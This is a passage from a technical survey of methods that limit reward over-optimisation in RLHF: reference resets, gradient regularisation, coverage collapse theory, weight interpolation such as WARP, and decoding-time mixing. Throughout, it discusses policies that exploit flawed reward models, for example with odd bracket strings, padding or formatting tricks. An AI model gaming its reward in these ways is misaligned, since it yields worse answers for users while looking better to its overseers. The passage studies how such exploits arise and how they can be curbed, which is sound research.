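Since i rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/i, Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker fixed penalty would work as well as resets. On the smaller Pythia model, they tried fixed penalties from 0.03 to 0.08, and penalties from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. A β of 0.3 is equivalent to 0.06 after five rounds and to 0.0375 after eight, so the fixed values covered much the same range. None of them matched resets on a plot of gold reward against KL divergence from the initial model.

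That differs from what Gao and colleagues found for ordinary KL penalties, where the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty's strength. Since resets raised the gold reward at a given distance in these runs, the policy must have taken a different path, not just gone further along the same one.

A direct comparison of two runs supports this. One used a fixed reference and a β of 0.06, and the other used resets and a β of 0.3. At step 1,200, where Ackermann and colleagues expected the two to match, the proxy rewards were indeed similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The β/i formula therefore roughly predicted the proxy reward and missed the difference in quality. (The formula is only approximate here in any case. The training code put the KL penalty in the loss, and GRPO's usual estimator in that position doesn't aim exactly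 at the optimal policy.)

The schedule of declining penalties described earlier used β/i in round i and kept the initial model as the reference. If every round converged, its optimum in each round would match that of resets with a constant β. In practice, the schedule beat a constant β without resets but fell short of resets. In round two, the schedule's penalty still pulls the policy towards the initial model, at half the strength, whereas after a reset the penalty keeps it near the policy that the previous round reached. This helps if that earlier policy is good, but would do harm if it had already learned an exploit.

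### Instruction-following on AlpacaFarm

The advantage largely disappeared when Ackermann and colleagues moved to following general instructions. They used prompts from AlpacaFarm and had GPT-4.1 Nano both supply the preferences for the reward model and judge the final answers. They tuned the penalty for each method and model size, and stopped each run early based on its win rate on training prompts. The table gives win rates against the reference answers for Qwen 2.5 models:

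| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |

Both forms of the penalty beat training without one at every model size. The two forms differed by only half a point at 0.5B and 1.5B, but at 3B the fixed reference scored 3.6 points higher.

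For the 1.5B model, the researchers repeated the entire process twice more, including supervised fine-tuning and training the reward model. The fixed reference reached 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% in the three runs, an average of 30.4%. Resets reached 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, an average of 30.6%. Resets did better only in the run with the most accurate reward model. Three runs can't establish a pattern, but this one would make sense, because resets allow more optimisation in total, and that helps more when the reward model makes fewer mistakes. Resets would then be least useful where over-optimisation is most severe.

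Several differences between the two tasks might explain why resets helped so much more with summaries. The summarisation reward models were trained on at least three times as many preference pairs. The 0.5B and 3B runs on AlpacaFarm lasted at most 500 steps, so at the default interval of 200 steps they had no more than two resets. Early stopping also makes resets less useful, because it ends a run before the decline they would prevent goes far. The experiments don't separate these possibilities. For a developer with a well-tuned KL penalty and a way to stop at the right time, the AlpacaFarm results give little reason to add resets.

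### Interval, optimiser and compute

The best interval between resets varies widely. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in dialogue, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that TR-DPO with an update every 64 steps lost to ordinary DPO, by 51.0% to 29.6%. It tied at 128 steps and won at 256, 512 and 1,024. With Llama 3, the best interval was 32 steps, and updating more often than every 16 steps made training unstable. The good Pythia runs had one to four resets, and the best Llama run had 14. KTO was more sensitive to the interval. On the Pythia dialogue task, it won with an update every 512 steps but lost 79.0% of comparisons at 1,024 and 88.0% at 64.

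Ackermann and colleagues trained the smaller Pythia summariser with GRPO for 1,500 steps at several reset intervals, and longer intervals generally gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence. They settled on 200 steps because 400 took too much compute for regular use. They recommend continuing each round well after the proxy reward has levelled off, whereas NVIDIA's team treated a plateau as a signal to reset.

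Runs of the same length with different reset intervals are hard to compare, because the interval also determines the number of rounds. With a β of 0.3, a 1,500-step run with 200-step rounds ends in its eighth round, at an equivalent β of about 0.04. With 400-step rounds, it ends in its fourth, at about 0.08. The longer interval therefore also keeps the policy closer to the initial model.

Reinitialising the optimiser is a separate intervention from resetting the reference, and it can affect training by itself. Adam, the optimiser in NVIDIA's runs and in those of Ackermann and colleagues, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the developer keeps these averages through a reset, then with the usual decay of 0.999, 82% of the average of squares still comes from earlier gradients 200 steps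 later. If the developer clears both averages, the first update moves every weight by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient. That update might be enough for a stalled run to start making progress again.

Separating the two effects requires runs that change only one of them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by three of the four researchers behind the GRPO summarisation experiments, included two such runs as controls for a method that retrains the reward model. One control moved the reference model and kept the original reward model. The other reinitialised the optimiser and the value function but kept the reference model and the reward unchanged.

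A reset takes almost no compute, since it only copies weights from one model to another. In preference training, hard updates lengthened Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs by about 3–4%. But a moving reference makes it impossible to save resources by calculating the reference model's probabilities for the whole dataset once and then unloading the model.

In reinforcement learning, resets require more compute mainly because they take more training steps. They work with a penalty several times stronger than usual, so each round makes less progress and the policy needs several rounds to get as far as it would with a weak fixed penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list the many extra gradient steps among the method's drawbacks. But early stopping can eliminate the extra training time. In the three repetitions on AlpacaFarm, the 1.5B runs with resets took an average of 28 minutes to reach their stopping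 point, compared with 30 minutes for those with a fixed reference.

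## Why reference resets might help: flat optima and preserved coverage

On summarisation, reference resets beat a weaker fixed KL penalty that should in theory have led to the same policy, so the path training takes must matter.

The simplest explanation is that resets let the policy move further from the original model. *FABSVer* (2026), which trains models to solve maths problems and check their own solutions, adopted resets because the reward grew slowly late in training while the KL divergence hardly changed. It argues that a fixed reference model limits the average reward a policy can reach at a given KL divergence. *Scaling Up RL* gives a related reason, that a growing KL term shrinks the policy's updates. Either could explain why a stalled run starts to improve again. But a smaller β also lets the policy move further, and neither a smaller nor a declining β matched resets when Ackermann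 and colleagues tried them on summaries.

They also rule out an explanation from TR-DPO, that resets may counteract DPO's tendency to make both the chosen and the rejected response less likely. That problem doesn't occur in methods such as GRPO, which train on the policy's own responses.

Ackermann and colleagues propose that long rounds lead the policy to settle in regions where the reward model is more accurate. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* instead proposes that ordinary training can make the best responses extremely rare, and that resets prevent this even when the reward has no errors.

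### From flat weights to accurate rewards

A maximum of the reward is flat if small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the average reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits are often sharp. A good answer usually stays good when a few words change, but a judge might, for example, give a wrong answer full marks only when it contains one odd arrangement of brackets, so a slight change in formatting would lose those marks.

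Their argument starts from a flat maximum, where any change to the weights up to a certain size costs at most ℓ in average proxy reward. To get from weights to responses, they treat a response as a point in a continuous space and the policy as a Gaussian (normal) distribution around a mean response, with a fixed spread. Changing the weights moves the mean, so moving the mean by a distance of up to D also costs at most ℓ. They assume that the proxy reward is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. The slope at the mean response is then at most

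ℓ/D + MD/2 + M × (average distance of a response from the mean)

If ℓ is 0.1, D is 1, M is 0.2 and the average distance is 1, the slope is at most 0.4. Two responses half a unit apart could then differ by more than 1 point only if at least one was more than 8 units from the mean, which almost never happens.

The last step assumes that the true reward also changes gradually, so that similar responses have similar quality. (The technical term is Lipschitz continuity.) If the proxy gives two similar responses very different scores, it must then be wrong about them. Suppose the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most u, but a share p of the pairs that the policy produces are similar and have proxy rewards more than K apart. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss is then higher than the true reward's by at least

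2 × (σ(K) − σ(u))² × p

With K at 3, u at 0.2 and p at 10%, the excess is at least 0.03.

This proves that sharp maxima cause errors, but flat maxima may cause them too. The formula gives only a lower bound on the excess loss. Flatness reduces p and therefore the bound, but the actual loss can remain high for other reasons.

The assumptions are also hard to apply to language models, which produce discrete text with no obvious measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance between a model's internal features, so that answers with similar meanings count as close. Even then, changing one digit can make a maths answer wrong, and they concede that the true reward in reasoning tasks may not change gradually.

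### Gradient norm, sharpness and reward model error

Training code can monitor flatness with little extra compute by tracking the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector. Stochastic gradient descent tends to drift towards weights where this norm is small, mostly in the later stages of training. With resets and a strong KL penalty, each round's reward levels off fairly early, which leaves the rest of the round for this drift. Ackermann and colleagues therefore recommend training well past the plateau.

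They tested the link on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia summariser. To measure sharpness, they changed the weights at random 32 times and recorded the largest drop in proxy reward. To measure the reward model's error, they used the gold model to label pairs of the policy's current responses and calculated the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs. In each round, the gradient norm spiked while the reward was rising and fell after the reward levelled off. Sharpness and the reward model's loss fell with the gradient norm, so the next round began in a region where the reward model made smaller errors.

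These three quantities could also fall together for a simpler reason. Late in a round, the policy's responses to a prompt may all receive similar scores. This shrinks the gradient, because the update weights each response by its reward minus the group's mean. Similar scores can also lower the Bradley-Terry loss without any improvement in ranking. A reward model that ranks 40% of pairs wrongly has a loss of 0.93 if the two scores in each pair differ by 2 points, but 0.67 if they differ by half a point. The share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly would be a better test than its loss.

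### Penalising the gradient directly

If a small gradient norm is what helps, training can aim for it without resets. Gradient regularisation maximises

J(θ) − (γ/2) × ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J(θ) is the average proxy reward for weights θ, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of every smooth peak, whether flat or sharp, so the penalty has its effect on the way up. Suppose γ is 0.001. A peak that rises 5 points over a distance of 0.1 has an average slope of 50, and the penalty at that slope is 1.25 points. A peak that rises 5 points over a distance of 5 has an average slope of 1, and the penalty is only 0.0005.

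The exact gradient of this penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it with a finite difference:

1. Compute g₁, the gradient of the training loss at the current weights θ. The loss is the negative of the reward.
2. Move the weights temporarily to θ + εg₁, where the loss is slightly higher.
3. Compute g₂, the gradient at this new point, using the same responses.
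4. Return to θ and take a normal training step, with g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁) in place of the gradient.

The difference between g₂ and g₁ shows how quickly the gradient changes nearby. In the maths experiments γ and ε were both 0.001, so g₁ cancels and the update uses only g₂. This update is very close to sharpness-aware minimisation, an established method for finding flat solutions.

The second gradient adds little to the running time because generating responses takes far longer than updating the policy. In one set of maths runs, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and gradient regularisation increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

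Ackermann and colleagues used gradient regularisation in place of the KL penalty. The table shows win rates for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K, with the earlier results for comparison:

| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
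| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with a rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | not tested | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with a rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | not tested | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | not tested | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | not tested | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation came first in every row. On AlpacaFarm at 3B, the researchers tried only one value of γ, compared with two values of β for the KL penalty and three for resets, so its lead there did not come from more tuning of its strength.

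In the three full repetitions at 1.5B, its average win rate was 32.6%, compared with 30.4% for the KL penalty and 30.6% for resets. It beat the KL penalty in all three repetitions and beat resets in the two with less accurate reward models, but it lost to resets by 2.2 points in the one with the most accurate reward model. We would expect this if its main benefit is protection against the reward model's errors.

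The runs with a judge fit the flatness explanation well. Without regularisation, the smaller policy's gradient norm rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. With gradient regularisation, training against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge gave about the same accuracy as unregularised training against a 4-billion-parameter one.

The runs with rule-based rewards are harder to explain this way. The GSM8K reward gave up to 3 points for formatting and only 2 for a correct answer, so a policy could score well by concentrating on format. Gradient regularisation led to slightly worse formatting and more correct answers. Both parts of the reward were accurate about what they checked, but their sum was a poor measure of mathematical ability.

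On MATH, a harder set of problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 57.6% with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without. On problems from the categories where the initial model did worst, accuracy without regularisation rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3% by step 1,000. With regularisation it reached 16.2%. The reward came from a rule that compares answers with known solutions, which doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, so a more accurate reward is unlikely to explain that difference.

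It is also unclear whether resets work by lowering the gradient norm. The best test would be the summarisation task, where resets helped most, but the main comparison there did not include gradient regularisation. For the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers report that strong gradient regularisation pushed the reward model's loss below its initial value. They did not see this with resets or a KL penalty, but they give no win rate. The only win rates for gradient regularisation on this task come from ablations with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, where the best was 58.4%. In the main experiments, the same model reached 62.2% with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets. The ablations used one run per setting and may have differed in length from the main experiments, so the figures may not be directly comparable. Still, if resets helped only by reducing the gradient norm,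 penalising it directly should have brought the win rate closer to 78%.

### Flat but wrong

A reward model can also be wrong over a wide, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could then cause over-optimisation, and that a low gradient norm would be misleading. They did not see this in their experiments and know of no proxy reward with such a region.

However, gradual biases seem a likely source. In the earlier example, the score rises steadily with length, so answers of similar length get similar scores. There are no sharp differences to detect, yet the reward model badly overrates long answers. Overconfidence could work the same way if the score rises a little with each caveat the policy drops. Flatness should therefore protect better against odd strings of brackets than against padding.

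### How training can lose the best response

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* studies a problem that can occur even with a perfect reward. It measures how easily a policy π finds the best responses by its response coverage:

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(best responses | prompt)

Coverage is the average number of attempts a policy needs to produce a best-scoring response, so lower is better. If a policy produces such a response 50% of the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, its coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51.

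In the idealised training of earlier sections, each step multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The response with the highest reward therefore always becomes more likely relative to the others. With ordinary gradient updates, the push on each response also depends on how often the policy produces it, so a common response with a good reward can get a larger push than a rare one with the best reward.

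The paper illustrates this with 102 possible responses. The best has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1/16, the second-best has a reward of 0.8 and an initial probability of 1/3, and the other hundred have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.33. The push on each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.04 for the best response and 0.16 for the second-best. After one step at the paper's learning rate, the probability of the second-best response rises from 33.3% to 36.9%, while that of the best falls from 6.25% to 6.16%. The average reward still rises, to 0.36.

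The paper calls this coverage collapse. As the second-best response takes over, the best one becomes rarer and has less influence on the policy's updates. Eventually the reward stops improving for a long time, because the policy hardly ever produces the only response that could raise it further.

The main lower bound concerns a similar problem with one prompt. The best response has a reward of 1, the second-best 1 − 3ε and the rest 0, and the initial coverage is 6. For any ε up to 1/64, if REINFORCE comes within ε of the best reward and stays there, it must first pass through a policy with coverage of at least

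e^(1/(4√ε)) / 7

The number of steps also grows exponentially in 1/√ε, even with exact gradients and with or without a KL penalty towards the initial model. For the policy to finish within ε of the best reward, the penalty's coefficient β must be at most about 2.2ε, which is too weak to pull the policy back before coverage collapses.

The bound is large only when the required precision is very high. With ε at 0.0001, the policy must pass through a coverage of at least 10 billion. But the second-best response then has a reward of 0.9997, so a policy stuck on it loses almost no reward. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives a coverage of at least 1.7, which is uninformative because the initial coverage was already 6. The 102-response example shows that a much milder slowdown is also possible when the gap between the rewards is larger.

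### Small steps from a moving reference

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proposes a general remedy called approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), which combines reference resets with a strong KL penalty and trains in each round until the policy is close to that round's optimum. The strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference throughout the round, so the best response can't become much rarer along the way. At the round's optimum, the best response is at least as common as it was at the start, so the next round can begin from a policy that still produces it. Each round's improvement is small, but resets let the improvements add up.

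An earlier section gave the convergence rate for exact rounds. Real rounds are only approximate, and their errors could accumulate. The paper's main theorem shows that this doesn't happen if each of T rounds ends within a KL divergence of

1 / (64 C T² log(eT))

from its optimum, where C is the initial model's coverage. The final policy's average reward is then within β log(2C)/T of the best possible. For most prompts, every policy along the way also produces a best-scoring response at least half as often as the initial model did.

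Suppose C is 10 and β is 1. Getting within 0.1 of the best reward is guaranteed by 30 rounds that each end within about 0.0000004 nats of their optimum. That is far stricter than anyone aims for in a real training run. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so rounds that end further from their optima could also work.

The paper also bounds the total number of gradient steps for a simplified policy that adjusts only one layer on top of fixed features, with a reward that is linear in those features. The number grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε³, whereas for REINFORCE it grows exponentially in the worst case. Versions of the squared-loss method behind the Kimi models have similar guarantees. The theory does not cover features that change during training or responses built from many tokens, and real language models have both.

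In the 102-response example, training with a fixed reference and a β of about 0.04 took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. With resets and a β of about 1.3, it took 2,911 steps when rounds lasted 100 steps, and 520 when they lasted 10.

### The same guarantee with a flawed reward

APMD's guarantee, like the one for exact rounds, applies to whatever reward is used in training. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the highest-reward responses may be exploits, and resets would then keep them available and lead the policy to them. This is an inference from the theorem.

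Coverage collapse could even help in that case. In the three-response example from the section on the KL penalty, the exploit is so rare that the initial push on the good response is about 375 times as strong as the push on the exploit. If training follows exact gradients with a learning rate of 1 and no penalty, the policy soon gives the good response almost every time. The exploit takes over only after roughly 250,000 steps, and a real run would probably end long before then. With resets, a β of 1 and exact rounds, the exploit reaches 26% by the end of the second round.

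This protection works only because the exploit is rare and unrelated to the other responses. In a language model, training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones, so an exploit can become more common before the policy has ever produced it in full. If the exploit were already common, training would strongly reinforce it from the start.

Preserving coverage is therefore a good reason to use resets when the reward reliably checks the answer, but not when the reward comes from a learned model. It also doesn't readily explain the summarisation results. If resets had helped by preserving coverage, their most direct effect would have been a higher proxy reward. Instead, they gave a higher gold reward at a similar proxy reward, as the flatness explanation predicts.

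### Telling the explanations apart

Varying the length of each round is one way to test the two explanations. If resets help by leading to flatter optima, ending a round as soon as the reward levels off should remove most of the benefit, because the gradient norm falls mainly after that point. If they help by preserving coverage, a round can end once the policy is close to the round's optimum. Longer rounds worked better for summaries, which favours the flatness explanation, while shorter ones were faster in the 102-response example. But the number of rounds also changed in both comparisons. A fair test would keep the number of rounds and β fixed and vary only how long each round continues after the plateau.

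Researchers could also measure coverage during training. They could draw 1,000 responses per prompt from the initial model, keep the ones with the highest proxy reward, and track how likely the policy is to write them. If resets help by preserving coverage, these responses should become much less likely with a fixed reference than with resets, even while average reward rises. If their probabilities change the same way in both runs, preserved coverage can't explain the benefit of resets.

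Maths problems with reliable answer checks and no formatting reward provide another test, because resets can't help there by making the reward more accurate. If resetting only the reference model, without reinitialising the optimiser, still raised accuracy on hard problems, that would support the coverage explanation.

But the two explanations may overlap. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies sharpness-aware minimisation to training with checkable rewards and reports that it reduces distribution sharpening, the narrowing of a policy's outputs. This narrowing can reduce coverage, so finding flatter maxima may also preserve rare correct answers. That would help explain why gradient regularisation improved accuracy on the hardest MATH problems.

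Flatness and coverage can change together, so a correlation between gold reward and either one is weak evidence. A stronger experiment would train summarisers with a fixed reference and enough gradient regularisation to match the gradient norm of a run with resets. If the gold rewards matched at the same proxy reward, flatness would be enough to explain the benefit of resets. If resets still did better, they must also help in some other way.

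## Averaging the trained model with its starting point

KL penalties and resets act during training. A developer can instead let training finish, then move the policy part of the way back towards the initial model by averaging the two. Varying the proportions gives a range of policies to choose from after a single training run.

### Interpolating weights

The simplest method takes a point on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

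θ_mix = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

A mixing coefficient α of 1 gives the trained policy θ, and an α of 0 gives the initial model θ₀. At α = 0.3, the averaged model keeps 30% of every change that training made to the weights.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that works poorly, because the same feature may be in different neurons in each. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point mostly avoid this problem. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly relative to their size, so the outputs change roughly in proportion to the weight changes. Weighted averages of these models therefore usually work well, a property researchers call linear mode connectivity.

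Lowering α reduces drift but also reduces reward. Stopping training early does the same, but interpolation may offer a better trade-off. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for Elastic Reset, that each update moves the policy one unit in a useful direction and adds a random shift of size 1. After 300 updates, the policy has made 300 units of progress and its random drift has a variance of 300. Training for 1,000 updates and interpolating with α = 0.3 gives the same progress but multiplies the variance of 1,000 by 0.3², leaving 90.

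### The alignment tax on a 3-billion-parameter model

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared interpolation with other ways to preserve a model's existing abilities. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat conversations, then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness with a repeated form of best-of-n, in which the model imitates its own highest-scoring responses. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got worse, while common-sense question answering improved and then declined.

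The alternatives included early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, LoRA (which trains small add-on matrices), distillation from the initial model, and a moving-average method for which the researchers cite the Elastic Reset paper. Interpolation gave a better trade-off between reward and retaining old abilities than nearly all of them. It also compared well with a KL penalty in PPO and with replaying pretraining text. Replay did worse than interpolation on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data.

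Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2, which by their formula keeps a fifth of the change from training. They also found that the effect varies by layer, and that interpolating only the lowest third raised both the reward and the scores on old abilities, perhaps because both depend on the same basic features of words. They therefore gave each third of the network its own α and chose the three values to maximise the reward, with their average held fixed. Splitting the network into six or nine parts raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, so even this small search could overfit the reward.

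The tests of old abilities are independent of the training reward, but the reward scores in these experiments came from the researchers' own reward model. They ran a more independent check on Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO. With the layered version of interpolation, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, went from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score went from 37.5 to 38.9. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so chance could easily account for the difference in win rate. The results support interpolation as a remedy for forgetting in small models of that period, but provide little evidence about over-optimisation.

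### WARP, step by step

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined interpolation with two other kinds of averaging. They trained Google's Gemma 7B with REINFORCE against a large learned reward model, in rounds of four steps:

1. Train two copies of the starting model separately, each with a KL penalty towards an EMA of its own weights.
2. Merge the two trained policies.
3. Interpolate from the merged policy towards the round's starting model, with α at 0.3.
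4. Start the next round from the result.

Elastic Reset replaces the policy with its exponential moving average (EMA), whereas WARP uses the EMA as the reference model. WARP therefore resets the reference gradually, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. With a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 when the KL penalty coefficient β was 0.1 and −0.46 when it was 0.01. With the EMA as the reference and a β of 0.1, the reward rose above both levels. Without any penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps.

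**The merge.** Elastic Reset has no equivalent step, because it averages weights from a single run. The two runs in WARP differed only in the order of their prompts, yet their changes to the weights, δ₁ and δ₂, were almost at right angles. A plain average of two such changes is only 0.71 times as long as each one, which lowers both KL divergence and reward. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which restores the original length:

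δ_merged = (δ₁ + δ₂) / (2 cos(Ω/2)), where Ω is the angle between them

The merged policy had a higher reward than either original and a slightly higher KL divergence. A simple calculation suggests why. If each run's change consists of a part common to both runs and a part specific to that run, merging makes the common part about 40% larger and leaves the total length of the specific parts the same. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which interpolates between policies trained on different rewards, also suggests that averaging helps partly by reducing variance.

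Both methods include a step that pulls the policy back towards an earlier model. In Elastic Reset, the decay and the reset interval determine how far the policy returns, while in WARP the developer sets this directly with α. Interpolated policies had a higher reward at a given KL divergence than checkpoints from the training runs. Longer training improved the results even at low KL divergence, as the random-drift calculation predicts. But that calculation is at best part of the explanation, because it implies that KL divergence falls with the square of α. In the experiments, KL divergence fell almost in proportion to α, and the advantage came from the reward falling more slowly than the KL divergence.

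Unlike Elastic Reset, WARP does not limit the policy's total drift from the original model. It interpolates towards the start of the current round, and that starting point moves forward each round. If every round moved the policy equally far in the same direction, WARP would keep 30% of each movement and the total drift would grow without limit. The developer can still interpolate the final policy back towards the original model.

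The trade-off between reward and KL divergence improved in each of five rounds, by less each time. This is not evidence of better answers, because the reward came from the model used in training. Ramé and colleagues had no gold model, since they were already training against the largest reward model available, and they warn that it was accurate only near the initial model. They did compare answers side by side on held-out prompts, apparently with a language model as judge. Scores run from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better):

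| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EMA anchor only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Merging and stepping back therefore improved the answers, though the first round used twice as much training as the EMA anchor alone. After round 3, answer quality stopped improving even though the reward trade-off kept improving. The round-3 policy also beat Gemma 1.1 on all six public benchmarks, including school maths (66.8% against 55.6%), but WARP was not the only difference between the two models. Reaching round 3 took 46,000 training steps across all runs, compared with 9,000 for a single run.

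### EMA anchors since WARP

Zhang and Ba worked out how an EMA anchor affects training. Let the lag be the gap between the policy's weights and their average along one direction. If the reward gradient stays constant,

new lag = (η − c) × lag + s

where η is the decay, s is the step that the reward alone would cause, and c is the learning rate times β times the sensitivity of the KL divergence to that direction. Training is stable as long as c is below 1 + η. In the long run, the policy moves at a speed of

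s × (1 − η) / (1 − η + c)

With η at 0.99 and c at 0.01, the anchor halves the policy's speed. A fixed reference, where η is 1, reduces the speed to zero. An EMA anchor therefore slows drift without stopping it, so the policy keeps moving towards any exploit the reward favours.

Zhang and Ba tested the anchor by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. They also replaced the usual single-token estimate of the KL penalty with one that adds up the exact terms for the most probable tokens. These are the average accuracies on seven question sets:

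| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 31.2% |
| GRPO, EMA anchor | 34.8% |
| GRPO, EMA anchor and the best new KL estimators | 42–43% |
| WARP's form of the penalty, with an EMA anchor | 10.6% |

The estimator contributed more than the anchor. The last row differs because WARP subtracts the penalty for the whole response from the reward, so each token is also penalised for all later divergence. Zhang and Ba conclude that this does not suit long reasoning. However, Shah and colleagues found that putting the penalty in the reward worked better on maths problems than putting it in the loss, as is usual, so the failure may depend on the task or the tuning.

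On six maths tests, the full method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 50.3% to 52.8%. All these scores are based on known answers, so they measure quality well. But the training rewards were also reliable, so the results don't show whether an EMA anchor helps when a learned reward model overrates bad answers.

Averaging can also produce a better fixed reference. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini, 2024) uses a weight-averaged model as the reference for PPO and reports better results than ordinary PPO at a larger KL divergence. The tests included MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, where a separate language model judges the answers.

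### Mixing probabilities at generation time

A developer can also leave both models unchanged and mix their outputs as they generate text. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that this is equivalent to changing β after training. Their method, DeRa, starts from the familiar optimal policy for a KL penalty, π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Dividing by π_ref(y), raising the result to the power λ and multiplying by π_ref(y) again gives

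π_ref(y)^(1−λ) × π_β(y)^λ ∝ π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)/β)

The right-hand side is the optimal policy for a penalty of β/λ, so an equal mixture (λ = 0.5) has the same effect as doubling β. Values of λ above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained policy, as if β had been smaller. The result is exact for whole responses, but DeRa approximates it by mixing the logits, the scores that determine each token's probability, one token at a time.

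In the three-response example, mixing the policy trained with a β of 0.25 with its starting point, at a λ of 0.25, cuts the exploit from 99.4% of responses to 0.9%. But no mixture can achieve a higher true reward than training with the best KL penalty, because mixing only has the effect of training on the same flawed reward with a different penalty strength.

Liu and colleagues tested DeRa on Reddit summaries with a T5 model, a learned reward model, and Google's much larger PaLM 2 as a separate judge. For λ from 0.5 to 10, the mixtures performed much like policies retrained at the corresponding β. The sweep showed that the original β of 0.1 was too strong, and retraining confirmed it. Developers can therefore compare values of β without retraining for each one, if they have a judge they trust. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for generation, so Liu and colleagues suggest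 using DeRa to find a good β and then retraining once. Mixing the weights instead avoids the extra time and memory but gave worse results.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, avoid running two models by training a single one to imitate the mixture. They combined a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version that further reinforcement learning had made more accurate and more concise. On the MATH-500 test, which is scored against known answers, the new model with λ at 1.5 matched the further-trained version's accuracy (85.2%) and used slightly fewer tokens. With λ at 10, accuracy fell to 81.6%.

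They also applied DeRa with λ at 2 to chat models trained with DPO. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.2% to 28.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 25.2% to 36.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Two smaller models appeared to get worse, but their reported scores are identical, which suggests a copying error. Although the judges were separate from the training signal, a single test could still mislead. With another mixing method by Zhu and colleagues, raising λ from 1 to 2 improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's AlpacaEval score from 25.7% to 31.0%, but lowered its second-turn score on MT-Bench, which tests follow-up questions, from 6.7 to 5.6 out of 10.

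### Why an exploited habit can survive

Mixing shrinks every change that training made, whether it was an improvement, an exploit or random drift. What remains of a habit depends largely on how common it was in the initial model. Suppose training makes two habits nearly universal, and mixing acts on the logarithm of each habit's odds, as it does on logits:

| Habit | Initial model | Trained policy | Mixture at 0.5 | Mixture at 0.3 |
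|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd strings of brackets | 0.01% | 99% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Padding | 20% | 99% | 83% | 60% |

The mixture at 0.3 almost eliminates the brackets, but padding is still three times as common as at the start. The padding habit's contribution to the KL divergence falls much more than the padding itself, dropping by about 75%, from 1.54 to 0.38 nats. A phrase whose probability had drifted from 50% to 60% returns to 53%, which removes about 91% of its contribution. A developer who checks only the KL divergence and scores on old abilities could conclude that mixing had repaired the policy, even though it still pads most of its answers.

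The same reasoning applies to weight interpolation as long as logits change in proportion to the weights. Merging separate runs does not help if they learned the habit from the same reward model. WARP's spherical merge may strengthen the habit, because it enlarges the changes the runs share. Removing such a habit requires a better reward, which is why *WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages reward models instead of policies.

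## Retraining the reward model between rounds

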